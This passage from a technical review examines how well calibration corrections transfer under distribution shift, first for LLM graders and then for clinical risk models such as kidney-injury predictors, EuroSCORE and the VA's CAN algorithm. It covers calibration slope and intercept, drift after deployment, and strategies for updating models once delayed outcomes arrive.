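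Platt scaling here fits a slope and a constant. The constant partly reflects how often answers are correct on the source task, which may be why Platt scaling transferred less well than a temperature. Importance weighting did not improve it. A discriminator separated the source and target questions almost perfectly, and after Afrin and Shihab capped the largest weights, the remaining weights were nearly equal.

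Better models had more to lose from source recalibration:

| Graders | No recalibration | Platt scaling, source labels | Platt scaling, 16 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small models | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.278 |
| Four models with 7–9 billion parameters | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

Each task had only 40 questions, of which 24 were used for fitting when the task was the source and for testing when it was the target. Results for single transfers are therefore very noisy. The last row also covers only one model.

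*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives a more favourable result for reasoning models. Its method uses agreement between answers instead of labels. When the test languages differed from the calibration languages, the method had an ECE of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.14 and 0.17 for the models' own token probabilities. One variant, which relied on token probabilities, was well calibrated without shift but did worse than the raw probabilities when transferred between mathematics datasets.

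Two other studies change fine-tuning itself. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) and *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) each fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on one set of multiple-choice questions and reported better calibration on other sets. The first study also tested on history and psychology questions, which are further from its training set of elementary science questions.

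## Observed calibration drift in clinical prediction models

Benchmarks for X-rays and tissue images test calibration on shifts that researchers chose in advance, while hospital records show what happens to risk models as patients and care change over years. No label exists when a model makes a prediction, but the outcome usually becomes known within days or months, so researchers can check the model's calibration afterwards.

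Studies of clinical prediction models check calibration less often than discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC, or c-statistic, which is the chance that a random patient who has the outcome received a higher score than one who doesn't. Doubling every patient's predicted odds would make a well-calibrated model overestimate risk without changing its AUROC. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found calibration assessments for only a third of the models in clinical use. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* lists 13 studies of kidney-injury models, 11 of which reported no calibration result.

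### Calibration intercept and slope

Clinical researchers usually summarise calibration with two numbers instead of ECE. Let $t$ be the log-odds of the reported risk. Once outcomes are known, one fits

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid t)}{1-P(Y=1\mid t)}=a+b\,t$$

where $b$ is the calibration slope and $a$ the calibration intercept. A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Many studies estimate the intercept separately with the slope fixed at 1, and call it calibration-in-the-large. A negative value then means that the model overestimates risk on average. *Perioperative risk scores* explains that a slope below 1 means predictions are too extreme, such as a risk near 100% for patients of whom 75% have the outcome.

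| Reported risk | True risk if intercept is −1 and slope is 1 | True risk if intercept is 0 and slope is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 25% |
| 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 90% | 77% | 75% |

The slope $b$ is the multiplier $k$ from the blood-test example, so when the intercept is zero, the right temperature is $1/b$. If a model already overestimates the risk of a rare disease, raising the temperature makes its average prediction worse, because this pulls low risks towards 50% without correcting the intercept.

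### Nine years of kidney-injury predictions

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models to predict hospital-acquired acute kidney injury, including regressions, a random forest and a neural network. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested each on admissions from the next nine years.

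All seven models kept their ranking ability, with c-statistics of roughly 0.75, but overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over time for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the random forest and neural network, which also stayed calibrated over a wider range of predicted risks.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that over the same period the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, while patients became older, took more medication and more often had a history of diabetes or cancer. Davis and colleagues found that the changing injury rate was strongly linked to the growing overprediction. Changes in how strongly each predictor was associated with injury coincided with growing differences in calibration between the models.

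The risk of kidney injury for a given kind of patient probably fell, which is a conditional shift. Neither label shift nor covariate shift alone explains the falling injury rate well, because patients became older and sicker over the same period. Age and diabetes usually raise the risk of kidney injury, so under label shift, fewer injuries should have come with younger, healthier patients. Under covariate shift, the older and sicker patients should have had more injuries. If the change had been a pure label shift, correcting for the new class proportions would have subtracted 0.23 from every log-odds, turning a reported risk of 20% into 16.5%.

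*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* extends the comparison to deaths within 30 days of admission. The random forest, the neural network and a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients were less sensitive to changes in patient mix than the other models. Since one of the three is a regression, model flexibility alone does not explain the difference.

### When scores and outcomes move apart

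EuroSCORE, which predicts in-hospital death after heart surgery, drifted more. Van Calster and colleagues describe a check of its predictions on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

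Patients were getting older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, so the model's rising predictions were a reasonable response to its inputs. The explanation suggested in the check was that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients. The same improvements would lower each patient's risk.

This combination would cause the label-free methods described earlier to produce wrong probabilities. Even if someone had recalibrated EuroSCORE perfectly in 2001, its average prediction would still have risen afterwards. EM raises its estimate of the death rate whenever the average score exceeds the source rate, so it would have adjusted the probabilities upwards while deaths fell. Importance weighting would have given more weight to high-risk patients but kept their old death rates.

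The Care Assessment Needs (CAN) algorithm estimates the chance that a veteran will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) studied it using 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Although the AUROC stayed stable, the model was miscalibrated in the highest risk groups, where its predictions matter most for care.

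Nineteen inputs, including office visits, telehealth use and laboratory values, had shifted noticeably, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Kolla and colleagues tried removing the inputs that had shifted or strongly influenced the score and retraining the model on 2016 data, which requires no new labels. This did not reduce the drift in any of their six measures of classification performance, such as the false positive rate.

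The outcome itself was probably part of the problem, because hospitalisation depends on access to hospitals as well as on illness. Kolla and colleagues note that quarantine measures can reduce hospitalisation. Recalibration would also do little for staff who use CAN, because they see a percentile rank, and any correction that keeps the order of the scores would leave the same tenth of veterans in the high-risk group. The share of this group who were later hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

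### Drift in the slope after deployment

In several records, the level of risk changes but the calibration slope barely does. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* calls this "level drift" and contrasts it with "structural drift", in which the model needs new coefficients. In its registry of Silesian intensive care units from 2010 to 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed between eras. The slope still stayed near 1 because the changes partly cancelled out, and only the intercept needed correcting.

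*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports a different pattern in four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds during 18 to 24 months of use.

| System | AUROC, before deployment | AUROC, after month 6 | Slope, before deployment | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, after month 6 | Intercept, after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
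| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | −0.36 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| Diagnosis in clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | −0.17 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | −0.19 |

Outcome rates barely changed, so adjusting for new class proportions would not have corrected the slopes. Some of the decline in slope reflects the loss of ranking ability. In the two-Gaussian model, if the spread of scores within each class stayed the same, the deterioration system's fall in AUROC would lower its slope from 1.01 to about 0.85, which is about half of the observed fall.

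Calibration slopes were lower when more inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, were missing or late. These gaps and delays can be detected immediately, whereas outcomes took between a day and eight weeks to arrive. Kopanitsa recommends using missing and late inputs as early warnings. They cannot replace labels for recalibration, because a rise in missing data does not determine the new slope or intercept. The evidence that missing data causes miscalibration is also limited, because both increased over the same months.

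Calibration can also fail without obvious warning. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a model on 152 later patients and found no significant change in the outcome rate or in any of the six predictors, yet the calibration slope was 0.58 and the intercept −1.23. This resembles the earlier example of two worlds with the same unlabeled data. However, a test on 152 patients can miss moderate shifts, and overfitting during development also lowers the slope on new patients.

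### Taking a correction to another hospital

A correction fitted at one hospital can work well at another if the error has the same cause at both. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) tested an ensemble that detects weak pumping of the heart from electrocardiograms. On 4,092 recordings from outside the development data, the average predicted risk was 28.4%, but only 8.7% of patients had the condition. The calibration intercept was −2.01, far from the ideal of 0, but the slope was 1.06, close to the ideal of 1.

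Platt scaling, fitted only on the original validation data, lowered the average predicted risk to 8.6% and brought the calibration slope to 0.99 and the intercept to 0.02. It also halved the Brier score, from 0.121 to 0.061. Predicting the base rate for every patient would have scored 0.080 on this two-class version of the measure, so the recalibrated predictions were informative as well as calibrated. However, this improvement is weak evidence that Platt scaling can correct for a shift, because the developers had deliberately oversampled and upweighted patients with the condition during training, which inflated the predicted risks everywhere.

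A single temperature fitted on source data cannot calibrate a model at every site if the sites need different corrections. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* fitted a temperature on one intensive care database and applied it unchanged to three others. Among the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, the model underestimated 30-day mortality in the original database and one of the new ones, and overestimated it in the other two. *A framework and analytical exploration for a data-driven update* found that an intensive care score fitted on one European database was well calibrated on another, but that scores did not transfer between continents.

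The slope may transfer better than the intercept. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The slope expected in a new cohort ranged from 0.34 to 0.66, so predictions were too extreme almost everywhere. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths ranged from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model could greatly overestimate or underestimate deaths in a new hospital. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, the slope was 0.93 in London and 1.01 in the North East of England. The intercept was almost zero in the North East but 0.46 in London, where the odds of the outcome were about 1.6 times those predicted.

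More precise laboratory measurements can also disturb calibration, as in the blood-test example. Van Calster and colleagues warn that measuring predictors under stricter protocols than those used during development can worsen a model's performance.

*Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations* directly compares an ensemble with methods for transfer between domains. On patients in Virginia, the ECE was 0.011 for the ensemble, 0.026 for a causal transfer method, 0.039 for a domain-adversarial network and 0.744 for a model trained only on the source. These figures need caution because the study computed ECE and Brier scores from different versions of the predictions. The source-only model's reported Brier score was 0.204, but an ECE of 0.744 implies a Brier score of at least $0.744^2=0.55$ for the same probabilities. The study also had labelled Virginia data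 for training, so it does not test correction without target labels.

### Updating with delayed outcomes

The usual clinical remedy is to wait for outcomes and refit part of the model. The smallest update changes only the intercept and requires little more than the observed event rate. Logistic recalibration changes the intercept and slope, and a full refit re-estimates every coefficient. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every strategy beat leaving the model unchanged, but that refitting never did better than recalibration and often required much more data.

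*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* gives an example from the pandemic. After every 500 new patients, its system checked calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the average gap between predicted and observed survival exceeded 0.03. All the updating methods reduced this gap by about 0.10 compared with the original model. Changing only the intercept worked almost as well as changing both the intercept and the slope.

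Updating a model more often does not always improve its calibration. In simulations with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updated models had slightly worse intercepts and slopes than the original, presumably because each update adds sampling noise. Davis and colleagues later developed a procedure that updates a model only when monitoring shows a need. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports that the procedure retrained a kidney-injury model once and recalibrated it twice over six years. The resulting calibration was better than with annual retraining or with the original model, which overpredicted risk.

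These methods solve an easier problem than label-free recalibration because they use labels to measure the error they correct. However, they have to wait for those labels, and calibration can drift in the meantime. The log-odds of the CAN outcome fell about as much between the 2018 and 2019 scores as the log-odds of kidney injury had in nine years. An intercept fitted to the earlier CAN outcomes would have overpredicted the later ones by about a quarter. Kidney injury declined slowly enough that using year-old labels would have caused overprediction of only two or three percent.

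Small hospitals also wait longer for enough labels. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that checking a model takes at least 100 to 200 patients with the less common outcome. At an event rate of 3%, that means 3,300 to 6,700 patients in total.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Even complete labels can mislead once doctors act on a model. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk without treatment, and the model predicts this correctly. Doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, the treatment halves the risk, and 20% of the group have the outcome. The model now appears to overestimate risk twofold. If someone recalibrates it to predict 20%, doctors stop treating these patients and the rate returns to 40%.

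Both numbers are correct. The 40% is the risk without treatment, which doctors need when deciding whether to treat, and the 20% is the risk under the hospital's current practice. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. We therefore cannot tell from predictions and outcomes alone whether a model has become too pessimistic or has helped prevent the events it predicted.

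Other changes are just as hard to separate. Kolla and colleagues expect many of the shifts in CAN's inputs happened together, since fewer visits also mean fewer laboratory tests. They did not measure how the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. Davis and colleagues linked overprediction to the falling rate of kidney injury, but the rate may have fallen because of better prevention, different patients or different recording. Without labels, each cause would need a different correction, whereas an update based on later outcomes can restore agreement with current practice without identifying the cause.
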